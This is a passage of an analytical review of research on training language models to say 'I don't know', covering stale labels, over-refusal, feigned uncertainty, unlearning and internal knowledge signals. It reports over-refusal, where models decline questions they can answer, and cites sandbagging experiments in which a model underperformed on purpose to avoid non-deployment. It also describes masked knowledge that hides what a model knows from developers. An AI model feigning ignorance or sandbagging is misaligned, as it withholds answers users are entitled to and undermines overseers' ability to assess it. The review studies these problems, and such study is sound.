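change = (correctness after rehearsal) − (correctness before).

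The formula in the body of the paper subtracts the initial model's certainty instead of its correctness. This appears to be a misprint, because the appendix defines the change as the difference between the two accuracies.

The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Of the 5,175 questions with an initial correctness below 0.5, 69% improved after rehearsal, which is striking because the training data contained almost nothing new. But this figure includes any rise, however small, so it doesn't mean that 69% of the labels went out of date. On MMLU, correctness is the probability that the model gives to the right letter, so a question that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 has improved, but "I don't know" is still a good label for it.

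The rise may not even involve knowledge. Of the questions that started at 0.5 or above, only about 13% improved in the same run. A model that had merely become less decisive, spreading its probability more evenly over the four letters, would produce this pattern too, because the right letter would gain where it had been unlikely and lose where it had been likely. (Questions that start near 1 also have little room to rise, so this is only a possible explanation.)

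The appendix reports a much smaller effect on TriviaQA, where 12% of the 42,457 low-scoring questions improved after rehearsal on 1,000 questions and 22.5% improved after rehearsal on 8,000. Correctness on TriviaQA is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so some of these improvements are luck. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly stays at 30%, the question will score higher on a second set of ten samples than on the first about 40% of the time. The published counts don't include how many questions crossed the threshold of 0.5, which is what we would want to know.

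CRaFT then drops every low-scoring question that improved in rehearsal. It doesn't relabel these questions with an answer, and it doesn't test the model again during the real training. The filter is a forecast based on a training run without any "I don't know" examples. The labels it keeps are still fixed, though there are fewer of them and they may stay accurate for longer. The paper also gives two versions of the rule for dropping questions. The printed algorithm keeps an "I don't know" label only if the question's score fell, which would exclude questions the model never answered correctly before or after rehearsal, even though these are the clearest unknowns. A figure caption excludes only the questions whose scores rose, which makes more sense.

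### What the filter achieved

The CRaFT researchers tested the method on two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their training sets contained four "I don't know" examples for every question with an answer. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent, were these, with refusals making up the rest:

| | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
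| No training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| No training, but the prompt allows "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
| Standard recipe | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Recipe with the rehearsal filter only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 11.2 |
| Recipe with the certainty filter only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

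The paper presents CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but CRaFT models refused more questions than the standard recipe in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. In seven of the eight, they also gave fewer correct answers. The improvement is in the researchers' combined score, which works out as

score = C − W × (C₀ / W₀),

where C and W are the tuned model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and C₀ and W₀ are the initial model's. A model that abstains at random scores zero, because it loses right and wrong answers in proportion. For Llama 3 on MMLU, one wrong answer costs about as much as two right ones bring in. CRaFT raised the score there from 20.4 to 34.0 by removing 12 points of wrong answers at the price of 10.6 points of right ones. This is a real gain for someone who minds errors more than refusals, and the score beat the standard recipe whichever of four rehearsal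 sizes they used. But it isn't a reduction in over-refusal.

The row for the rehearsal filter alone is the most relevant to stale labels. The filter removes the labels most likely to go stale, and correct answers fell in all eight combinations. If stale labels were a major cause of over-refusal, removing these labels should have brought back some correct answers. The combined score rose in six combinations, stayed level in one and fell in one.

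This test is confounded, though, because the researchers kept the four-to-one ratio. They replaced each "I don't know" label that the filter removed with another, typically on a question that the model was getting worse at. The filtered set therefore had as many "I don't know" labels as before, with fewer confusing exceptions, and training on it might well make a model abstain more. A better test would compare fixed and refreshed labels on the same questions, with the same number of "I don't know" labels in each set.

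### Other causes of over-refusal

Some over-refusal happens without any tuning. When the CRaFT researchers told the untuned models that they could reply "I don't know", Llama 3's correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 66.8% to 53.9%. In three of the four combinations of model and training subject, this instruction alone reduced correct answers more than the standard recipe did. The researchers included a similar instruction when they tested the tuned models, so part of those models' over-refusal may come from the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this problem is general, and that models abstain on questions they could answer because the prompt gives them the option. Irrelevant documents can also trigger over-refusal. When Zhou and colleagues put ten of them in the prompt, the untuned Qwen model refused 35.5% of the questions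 it should have answered, compared with none before.

Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced correct answers. Llama 3 lost 11.8 points on TriviaQA after training on answers alone, compared with 21.4 points under the standard recipe. The two losses may have different causes, but it would be a mistake to attribute all 21.4 points to "I don't know" labels, let alone to outdated ones.

Many labels are also wrong from the start. If a model must answer a question correctly ten times out of ten to avoid the label "I don't know", a question that it answers correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of getting that label. Marking adds more errors. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. In an earlier test on TriviaQA, this method agreed with human markers about 90% of the time. A variant of *R-Tuning* works without an answer key. It samples ten answers to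 each question and ranks the questions by how much their answers vary, then labels the most varied half as unsure, which it would do even if the model knew nine-tenths of the material.

Cheng and colleagues found that models also refuse more as the share of "I don't know" labels in the training set rises. These labels made up roughly a quarter of the training set in *Alignment for Honesty*, which had the mildest over-refusal, and four-fifths in CRaFT. Cheng and colleagues also tried labels from two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. These are a reasonable stand-in for stale labels, which also describe a model other than the one in training. The share of questions that Llama-2-7B-chat knew but refused rose from 19.24% to 27.68% with Mistral's labels and 36.37% with Baichuan's. However, both sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong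 labels from the effect of more abstention.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that the labels alone determine how much a model over-refuses. Cheng and colleagues also used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, with preferences based on the same fixed sorting into known and unknown. This model answered 39.30% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 28.57% after supervised fine-tuning. But it also refused only 70% of the unknown questions, which it should have refused, compared with 84%. So a large part of the difference is a general shift toward answering.

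*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the CRaFT researchers, found something similar when it reran both methods with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. With the standard recipe, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave correct answers to 52.2% of TriviaQA questions, up from 41.3% with full fine-tuning, but it also gave wrong answers to 35.9%, up from 18.3%. Training fewer weights may have kept more labels accurate, or the model may just have learned less about abstaining.

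*GRAIT* estimates how each training example will affect the model using gradients, the directions in which an example pushes the model's weights. It selects the "I don't know" examples that do most to make the model abstain on unknown questions, and emphasizes those that do so without making it abstain on known ones. The two effects are hard to separate. On MMLU, examples that pushed the model harder to refuse unknown questions also tended to push it harder to refuse known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. The researchers conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated". They measured this at the outset, when the labels were still true, so refreshing the labels wouldn't get rid of it. They acknowledge that *GRAIT* treats training as static, so it does nothing about labels that go stale later.

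There is better evidence for static conflict, though its effect doesn't always run in the direction CRaFT predicted. Zhu and colleagues varied which known questions they kept in the training set. When they kept the ones that Llama 3 answered most reliably, the tuned model refused about 43% of MMLU questions. When they kept the least reliable ones, which look most like the unknown questions, it refused only 11% and got many more wrong. In this case, similar questions with opposite labels made the model abstain too little, probably because training on answers to borderline questions teaches it to attempt others like them.

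An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, removed borderline questions from the training data. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and kept only the quarter of the questions furthest from the classifier's dividing line, on either side. On TriviaQA, a combined measure of answering and abstaining well rose from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen 3. They achieved these modest gains with fixed labels, without tracking any change in knowledge. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) also reports that contradictory labels on similar inputs hinder fine-tuning in general, but there, putting the conflicting examples into separate batches worked better than deleting them, and raised one model's score from 82.3% to 85.1%.

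The order of training is another possible cause. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline harmful requests and to abstain on unknown questions. The models lost a substantial share of their correct answers when the safety training came first, but not when it came second. Most of the experiments above used the more damaging order, because they started from chat models such as Llama-2-chat, which had already had safety training.

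The results on the two datasets in *CRaFT* also suggest that stale labels are not the main cause of over-refusal. After rehearsal, 69% of the low-scoring questions in MMLU improved, compared with 12% in TriviaQA. If stale labels caused most over-refusal, the loss of correct answers should have been larger on MMLU. But under the standard recipe, Llama 3's share of correct answers fell by 2.9 points on MMLU and 21.4 on TriviaQA. *CRaFT* used LoRA for MMLU and full fine-tuning for TriviaQA, which accounts for some of the gap. In *GRAIT*, which used LoRA for both, the loss on TriviaQA was still 10.2 points.

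Stale labels therefore probably explain only a small part of the over-refusal these studies measured after a few passes of fine-tuning. They could matter much more when developers reuse old labels after a later training stage, such as reinforcement learning that improves factual recall.

The usual measurements also miss the most direct effect of a stale label, because they define over-refusal by what the initial model knew. If a tuned model has since learned an answer but still says "I don't know", Cheng and colleagues' scoring counts this as a correct refusal. The CRaFT paper criticises the measure for this reason, but its own score counts only the answers the model gives, so it misses the withheld ones too. Finding them requires making the tuned model answer the questions it refuses and marking the results, which is also the first step in refreshing the labels.

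## The difference between being unsure and pretending to be unsure

When a tuned model has learned an answer but still replies "I don't know", the reply is false. It may also be dishonest or badly calibrated, and each of these faults needs a different measurement.

### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

In a call for research on truthful and honest AI, Owain Evans describes a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes. In practice, the two don't always improve together. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which covered 27 models, factual accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training, but larger models didn't stop stating falsehoods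 under pressure.

On these definitions, a truthful system may refuse to answer, because "I'd rather not say" implies nothing about what it knows. But "I don't know" is false if the system knows the answer. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) gives an example in which models tuned by three earlier methods were asked for an airliner's passenger capacity and replied that the answer "is unknown". This implies that nobody knows the answer, which is false whether or not the models had the figure.

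A false "I don't know" is dishonest only if the model in some sense believes that it knows, which is harder to establish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) objects to equating honesty with saying what one believes. It argues that the norms of honesty depend on the speaker's social role, and that nobody has specified the role of AI systems clearly enough to tell which norms apply. A speaker's role also affects when they should express doubt. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure of an answer should give it, and is still being honest, while a pharmacist who is 70% sure of a dose should admit to being unsure.

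Calibration is a property of averages, so a well-calibrated model can still misstate how confident it is about a particular fact. Suppose Yona and colleagues' model, which attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, gets 60 of 100 questions right every time and the other 40 wrong every time. If nothing in the model distinguishes the two groups, 0.6 is the best confidence it can report. If its internal activity does distinguish them, its stated confidence leaves out that information and understates its knowledge of the 60. Calibration is also measured only on questions where the model states a confidence, so a model could be perfectly calibrated in every answer it gives while denying all knowledge of chemistry.

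### A behavioural test

Feigned uncertainty means saying "I'm not sure" about something the model can reliably answer when asked another way. To test for it, a developer asks one checkpoint a question as a user would and records how often it abstains. The developer then asks again, requiring an answer, and repeats both steps with other wordings. Suppose a model abstains in 9 of 10 attempts when asked to name the Han Solo film. The uncertainty is feigned if the model names *Solo* in 38 of 40 attempts when it has to answer, but if it does so in only 12 of 40, it has good reason to be unsure.

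Clinicians have a related test for faked memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who can't answer a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so a score well below chance means the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. Stale labels train a model to abstain, not to avoid the right answer, so it should score well above chance when it has to choose. Scores at chance are harder to interpret in models than in people, because the small models in the study, when told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

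A third way to look for knowledge that a model denies having is to read its internal activity. Zhou and colleagues found that confidence measurements could still separate correct refusals from mistaken ones in some models tuned to refuse. But internal evidence alone is weak grounds for calling uncertainty feigned, since a classifier can recognise right answers that the model never produces in a thousand attempts. Such evidence is a good reason to run the behavioural test on a question, but it can't replace that test.

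Four kinds of case show where the test needs care.

A model may have memorised "I don't know" as the reply to one exact wording of a question. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on such replies tends to build a superficial link between the phrase and certain patterns in the question, and that this link often fails to carry over to reworded questions. The uncertainty is feigned under the test, but the damage is limited to some wordings, so checking only the original one would overstate it.

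A model may refuse to discuss a whole topic. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused, deflected or stated falsehoods, but sometimes answered correctly. Occasional correct answers aren't reliable enough to show knowledge, but the models could also judge which of their own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could, which is better evidence. If a model knows about a subject, saying "I have no information about that" would be feigned uncertainty, while "I can't discuss that" would only be evasive.

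A model may easily mix up the two kinds of reply. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety reasons shift a model's internal activity in similar directions. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, though one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. So a model trained to avoid a topic might also come to claim ignorance of it, although the study didn't test this.

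A developer may also want a model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. That model should abstain on a question that it gets right 80% of the time. If the test counted 80% as reliable, it would misclassify the abstention as feigned uncertainty, so it has to use the developer's threshold. The model could truthfully say "I'm not sure enough to answer" here, but "I have no idea" would be false.

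Finally, a model may have lost access to a fact that its weights still hold. If no ordinary question gets the model to state the fact, "I don't know" is an honest reply, but it may stop being honest after further training. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of certain news articles, then fine-tuned it on general conversation data to repair its ability to answer questions. Much of the suppressed knowledge came back, although the new data were unlikely to contain it.

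### What "pretend" implies about intent

Someone who pretends to be unsure normally wants to mislead. *Truthful AI* (2021) includes a similar motive when it defines a lie as a false statement chosen strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for truth. A model can say "I don't know" without any such strategy, because an outdated training label made that reply more likely. This fits better into the paper's category of negligent falsehood, which covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this.

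Some evidence suggests that models can underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that much of this evidence depends on the set-up. In one experiment, the model was instructed to answer wrongly if a right answer might provide dangerous information. In another, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It then did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. The second experiment comes closer to showing intent, but neither involved a model that had learned to express doubt from mislabelled examples. In the experiments on "I don't know" training, "feigned uncertainty" is therefore best read as a mismatch between what a model says it knows and what it can answer, whatever the cause.

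### Training a model to say it has forgotten

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model for privacy or safety reasons, which they call unlearning. One method is to fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted facts. The model knows the answers when fine-tuning starts, so the labels are intentionally false from the first training step. These experiments therefore give the most direct evidence of how training on a false "I don't know" label affects a model's knowledge of a fact.

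*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) gives a standard for real removal. Let *H* be the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely its probability is spread over the possible answers *y*:

*H* = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*).

If the model has lost the fact, *H* should be about the same as in a model never trained on it. A model that has only learned to withhold the fact will still put most of its probability on the right answer when it has to give one.

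Gu and colleagues tested "I don't know" training on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The tuned models often declined to answer open questions about the unwanted facts but kept high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them. This result, which the researchers call masked knowledge, meets the behavioural test for feigned uncertainty, at least for the subject as a whole. It suggests that a false label mostly changes the model's replies and leaves the fact in place. However, the training concentrated on one subject, so it may have affected the replies more than stale labels scattered through a large dataset would.

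Gu and colleagues also trained a model to say "I don't know" after another method had removed most of the target knowledge from it. The model declined 63% of the questions, but it repeated only about 40% of those refusals when the researchers asked again. They count an abandoned refusal as dishonest. This is too broad, because if the model then guesses wrongly, the original refusal was appropriate. An unstable refusal is feigned uncertainty only if the answer that follows is reliably correct.

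In one control, the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. Models that had unlearned information through a different method, which lowers the probability of the old answers, chose it very often. When the researchers changed that option to "I like the weather in California", the models still chose it about as often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose each sentence about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. The models had learned to prefer the last option rather than to express doubt.

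*R-TOFU* (2025) describes the most literal form of pretending to be unsure. One language model writes reasoning that simulates confusion and reaches no answer, and developers train another model to imitate it. In this case, the developers intend the pretence.

Some unlearning methods leave facts more intact than others. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), the best of several sampled answers often still matched the truth closely after unlearning if the model had learned the fact in pretraining. The match was weaker for facts about invented authors that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this is because the unlearning could use the exact data that had taught the model those facts, which is rarely possible for pretraining. Most facts behind stale labels probably also come from pretraining, so they are the kind that training on a false "I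 don't know" is least likely to erase.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

If models have an internal signal of whether they know something, researchers could compare it with the models' answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mostly on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another mostly on unknown ones, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

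The researchers then changed these features, which is called steering. When they raised the unknown-name feature, the chat model declined to answer nearly every question about unknown names, and also one about a famous basketball player. Raising the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so later training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusing to answer.

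*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default in conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" instead, expressing doubt about a fact it knew. But they had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and raising the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

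A later study suggests the caution was justified. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features at values that occur naturally. The features still separated known from unknown names fairly well, scoring 0.87 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strongly steering the unknown-name feature still raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But setting it to a high value within its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

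Che and Li also asked the model about the same things using common and obscure names, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that point from the common-name prompt into the obscure-name one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The feature indicates familiarity, but it doesn't seem to enable the model to recall the facts. Another follow-up, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), found an internal direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but pushed the output away from words such as "fictional" and towards the start of a made-up answer.

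Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision itself in ten models. Just before each reply, they compared the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an abstention:

margin = (best answering token's score) − (best abstaining token's score).

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched the model's reply about 98% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but 27% of them still had a margin of zero or above. A small classifier that read the parts of the network behind the margin made better decisions than the model did, and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The models therefore had information about whether a question was answerable that they didn't use in their replies. Questions were unanswerable either because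 nobody knows the answer or because a supplied text lacked it, so the study doesn't show that models can detect facts they have recently learned.

An internal signal is limited evidence that a model is feigning uncertainty. If a model says "I don't know" when its internal activity indicates that the subject is familiar, the reply may be false. But familiarity with a name isn't knowledge of the particular fact, and the model may not have used the signal in choosing its reply.

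### Does false doubt spread to other dishonesty?

Training a model to deny knowing things it knows might teach it to misreport other things too. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by training a model to say "I don't know" about facts it reliably knows and then measuring its honesty on unrelated matters.

Gu and colleagues came close to testing this when they measured honesty outside the unlearned subject. After the "I don't know" training, the model agreed with its own earlier answers on common-sense questions less often (83.0%, down from 89.6%), but it resisted misleading examples more often (67.5%, up from 51.6%). The results are mixed, and most of the "I don't know" labels were true because another method had already removed most of the knowledge.

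In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on wrong answers in narrow subjects, then tested whether it would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. On one set of factual questions, its honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 with wrong mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 with wrong medical advice. On another set, wrong mathematics raised the score.

Their second benchmark included a measure of sandbagging, the closest of their tests to feigned uncertainty. The sandbagging rate was 51.5% after training on severely wrong medical advice, compared with 36.4% after training on correct advice. Training on wrong mathematics or insecure code did not increase the rate. The percentages imply only about 33 test items, so the medical result rests on a difference of about five items.

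*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to contradict what they believed, and it reports that this can induce broader misalignment. It compared answers that assert a false outcome with a control set that asserts the true one. Its instructions for writing the answers forbid hedging, so the models learned false confidence. Training them to express false doubt might have a different effect, because false doubt resembles ordinary caution. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues by analogy that training models to deny having preferences should make their other reports about themselves less faithful. Pretending to be unsure is a similar kind of false denial, but the prediction still needs testing.

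A model that falsely denies knowing something may also come to believe its denial. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models trained to react in certain ways can take on beliefs that would explain the reactions. The training also changed how often the models answered "I don't know", usually increasing it. If stale labels had the same effect, a model might treat itself as ignorant of facts it could recall. Its reply would then be false but arguably honest. Asking the model whether it was sincere wouldn't reveal the error, but forcing it to answer the original question would.

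### Which is worse, false doubt or false confidence?

There is a good case that a mistaken "I'm not sure" does little harm compared with a confident error, which, as Gao pointed out, goes unnoticed. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings already favours confident inventions, because raters mark down admissions of ignorance. False confidence can also spread to users. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which making a model's advice available cut the rate at which people declined to answer from 44% to 3%. When there was no reward for being right, people's confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 while their accuracy fell.

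One confident error is indeed usually worse than one needless "I'm not sure". But feigned uncertainty concerns questions that the model reliably gets right, so abstaining on them prevents few errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c* and an abstention is worth nothing. Abstaining is better only if the correctness rate *r* satisfies

*r* < *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a model is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good to justify abstaining. That might be true of drug doses but hardly of trivia, though abstaining would also make sense if the user could look up the answer with almost no effort.

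False doubt also makes true doubt less informative. Suppose a model can't answer 40 of 100 questions and says "I'm not sure" on 36 of those. If it also says this on 4 of the 60 questions it can answer, 90% of its doubts are accurate. If it says this on 24 of the 60, only 60% are. Users who notice this may start pressing the model for an answer whenever it expresses doubt, even on questions where it would have to guess.

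False doubt also hides what a model knows. The unlearning experiments found masked knowledge, so a developer who checks for dangerous knowledge by asking direct questions may wrongly conclude that the model has none. The same mistake can enter the training data. If a developer assumes that a model doesn't know the answer whenever it abstains, and writes the next set of labels on that basis, facts that the model has learned to deny knowing will be labeled "I don't know" again, and each round of training will reinforce the denial.

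## Whether fixed labels can still teach a model to track its knowledge

Each training step on a fixed label makes the labelled reply more likely, but it also teaches the model some rule for when to give that reply. That rule determines how the model treats questions outside the training data. The case against fixed labels depends on the model learning only the labels. If the model instead learns to abstain whenever it can't recall an answer, it should start answering once it can recall one, even though the labels haven't changed.

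### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer tests a base model on 10,000 trivia questions and writes "I don't know" beside the ones it gets wrong, which are mostly about minor racecourses, forgotten films and small villages. A model could fit these labels by learning to abstain on questions about such topics. It would then have learned which kinds of questions were hard for an earlier checkpoint. If it later learned the name of a particular forgotten film, it would still abstain when asked for it, because the question would still resemble the ones labeled "I don't know".

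The model could instead learn to abstain when some internal signal of knowing is weak. This rule needs no new labels, because the signal changes along with the model's knowledge. The experiments that steered features for known and unknown names suggest that base models already contain something close to such a signal.

While few labels are stale, both rules produce nearly the same replies on the training data, so the loss hardly favours either. This changes as more labels go stale. Take 1,000 questions labelled "I don't know", and suppose the model has since learned to answer 300 of them. A model that consults its current knowledge misfits those 300 labels, while a model that has memorised the labels misfits none. To put this in terms of the loss, suppose the model that consults its knowledge abstains 95% of the time when it doesn't know the answer and 5% of the time when it does. Its average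 loss over the 1,000 examples is

0.7 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

A model that abstains 95% of the time on all 1,000 questions has an average loss of 0.05, whether 10 or 300 of the labels are stale. A model that consults its knowledge has an average loss of 0.08 with 10 stale labels, but a much higher loss with 300. A large share of stale labels therefore pushes the model away from consulting its knowledge much more than a small share does. If there are only a few stale labels, the model may memorise them as exceptions and keep the general rule.

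How much harm stale labels do depends largely on which rule the model has learned. If it has learned to abstain on questions that look hard, it will deny knowing the answers to such questions even after it learns them, including on questions that were never labelled. If it instead relies on a signal of whether it knows the answer, with some memorised exceptions, it will falsely deny knowledge mostly on the questions whose labels went stale. To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers need to test it on unlabelled questions whose answers it has learned or forgotten since the labelling.

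### The default reply to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning teaches a model a default reply for questions it knows nothing about. Fine-tuning can build on the answers that the base model already associates with familiar questions. The model has few such associations for unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of reply usually goes with them. The default is the single distribution over replies that minimizes total loss across all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the individual question.

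Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment with MMLU, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions, but the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as targets. As test questions became less familiar, the tuned model increasingly divided its answers between B and C. For TriviaQA, they measured unfamiliarity as the number of wrong answers in 12 samples from the base model. When they labeled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the tuned model abstained more on less familiar questions. When they placed the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, the model's abstention didn't vary with familiarity.

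So fixed labels teach something that extends to new questions, provided they match what the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing gave overly high scores on unfamiliar subjects, probably because its training data contained true claims it could not check. A reward model trained on samples from its own base model avoided this. Using it for reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries.

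But these results fit both rules. The researchers measured familiarity on the base model just before fine-tuning it, so the questions that were hard for the base model were largely the ones the tuned model couldn't answer.

A signal of whether a model knows an answer may also miss some kinds of ignorance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports training a Llama model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. When the wrong answers in training had no real connection with the subject of the question, the model learned to refuse 82% of new questions of the same type. When they came from a genuine association, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where they made their career, it refused only 33% of new cases. According to the paper, the internal states behind the second kind of mistake are specific to each subject, so the model has no common pattern to learn.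 This type of training may therefore teach a model to recognize when it has no relevant association, but not when a genuine association leads it to a wrong answer.

### Questions that one checkpoint answers and another doesn't

Separating the two rules requires a model's knowledge to change while the questions stay the same. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence estimators on early pretraining checkpoints of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, and tested them on later checkpoints. For Olmo 3, they trained on checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested on those from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three available checkpoints and tested on the last three.

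The trained estimator is an adapter, a set of LoRA weights that makes the checkpoint rate its proposed answer from 0 to 9. The researchers trained an adapter on early checkpoints and then attached it to later ones without further training. They compared it with self-consistency, which needs no training. In their version, the checkpoint generates ten likely answers, a program groups those that mean the same thing, and the probability of the leading group serves as the confidence. As a benchmark, they also trained adapters on the later checkpoints, using separate questions. They call this benchmark the oracle because a developer preparing for a future checkpoint would not have access to it.

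The main score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

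A high AUC over all questions doesn't show that an estimator tracks changes in knowledge. Wang and colleagues took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and reused the same numbers for later checkpoints. These copied confidences had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85, although they used no information from the later checkpoints. They were still predictive because most questions that are easy or hard for the early checkpoint stay that way.

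The researchers therefore built contrast sets, which contain only questions that one of two checkpoints answers correctly and the other answers wrongly. For example, a set would include the question of where the 1988 Breeders' Cup was held if the earlier checkpoint answered California and the later one correctly answered Churchill Downs. A rule based on difficulty gives both answers the same confidence because the question is the same, so copied confidences score exactly 0.5 on a contrast set.

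Because exactly one of the two answers is right, the researchers also adjust the confidences *p*₁ and *p*₂ before computing the AUC. The first becomes

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)],

and the second becomes the remainder. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.8 become 0.5 and 0.5, while 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.86 and 0.14.

The contrast sets are large. Between 40% of the way through pretraining and the end, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 6 points, but 753 of the 4,960 answers changed, 527 from wrong to right and 226 from right to wrong. If a developer had written "I don't know" beside every question the 40% checkpoint got wrong, about 26% of those labels would have been false by the end, not far from the 300 in 1,000 in the invented example. In the last tenth of pretraining, accuracy rose by less than a point while 538 answers changed. Some of these changes are probably close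 calls between two answers rather than real gains or losses of knowledge.

For Jeopardy, a set of quiz-show questions, the AUCs were these:

| Source of the confidence | Marin 8B, all questions | Marin 8B, contrast sets | Olmo 3 7B, all questions | Olmo 3 7B, contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from an earlier checkpoint's self-consistency | 0.831 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.500 |
| A fixed value that is higher for later checkpoints | 0.549 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.633 |
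| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.741 |
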